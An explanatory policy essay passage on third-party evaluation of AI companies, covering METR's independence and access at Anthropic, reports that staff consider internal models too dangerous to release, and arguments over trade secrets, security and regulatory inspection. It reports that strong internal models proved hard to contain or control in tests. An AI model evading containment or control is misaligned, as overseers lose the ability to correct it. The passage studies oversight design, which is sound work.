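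Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that it has such ties and shares a research centre with some AI company staff. These ties have not stopped METR from writing critical reviews. The objection about access is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot lawfully remove its supervisors.

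Anthropic has since offered better terms than those of the October review, which it could have blocked. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, with company hardware and office space. Anthropic will have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But these are the company's own terms, and no law requires it to keep them.

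### Models that staff consider too dangerous to release

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

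OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Employees who run these models know things that outsiders do not, though their fears do not measure a model's risk. METR's finding of low risk does not contradict those fears, because it covered models from July, while Axios was describing the companies' strongest models in November.

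Anthropic's reply is correct, and it shows a weakness in rules that depend on a model's release. If a company decides a model is too dangerous to sell, customers are protected from misuse, but the model never goes through the checks that come with a sale. The company may then run it internally with fewer safeguards and more access than a public model would have. A rule that only blocked dangerous releases could therefore leave the most dangerous models in use inside companies, where outsiders know least about them.

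### The companies' case for discretion

AI companies have serious reasons to want control over what they disclose. Their models and training methods are valuable trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, full publication could increase the risk that METR was studying.

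Security is another reason. A model that can automate research is an attractive target for rival companies and foreign governments, and every person who has details about it is another possible source of a leak.

Companies also want to move quickly on safety research, some of which needs unrestricted models. If researchers had to get approval for every experiment, they might take longer to find dangerous behaviour. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a document separate from its main safety policy, for having no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei made a related argument in reply, defending the framework as necessary for flexibility, and pointed to sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53.

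Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding information from competitors, and therefore from the public, but not from a regulator. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies give the FDA detailed trial plans and results before and during testing. The law protects both industries' secrets. METR also saw much of Anthropic's confidential evidence without publishing it.

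A company can keep a model secret and still protect it poorly. Strong protection is expensive and slows a company down, and Kwon and Casper argue that competition encourages companies to deploy first and accept more risk. An outside inspector could check whether a company's most valuable model is well protected.

The argument about research speed is strongest for small experiments in sealed environments. It is weaker for an agent that a whole company relies on, because such an agent can speed up the development of more dangerous models as well as safety research. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, for instance whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A company would then have few duties for a flawed model in a sealed test and many for an agent that could start training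 runs. This approach would still depend on companies reporting these facts honestly. A limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might miss a small, dangerous system or catch a large, harmless one.

Any of these schemes would need officials with secure facilities and enough expertise to understand what they were shown. California can receive confidential summaries without those facilities or that expertise, but it is unlikely to notice errors in them unless it sees the underlying data.
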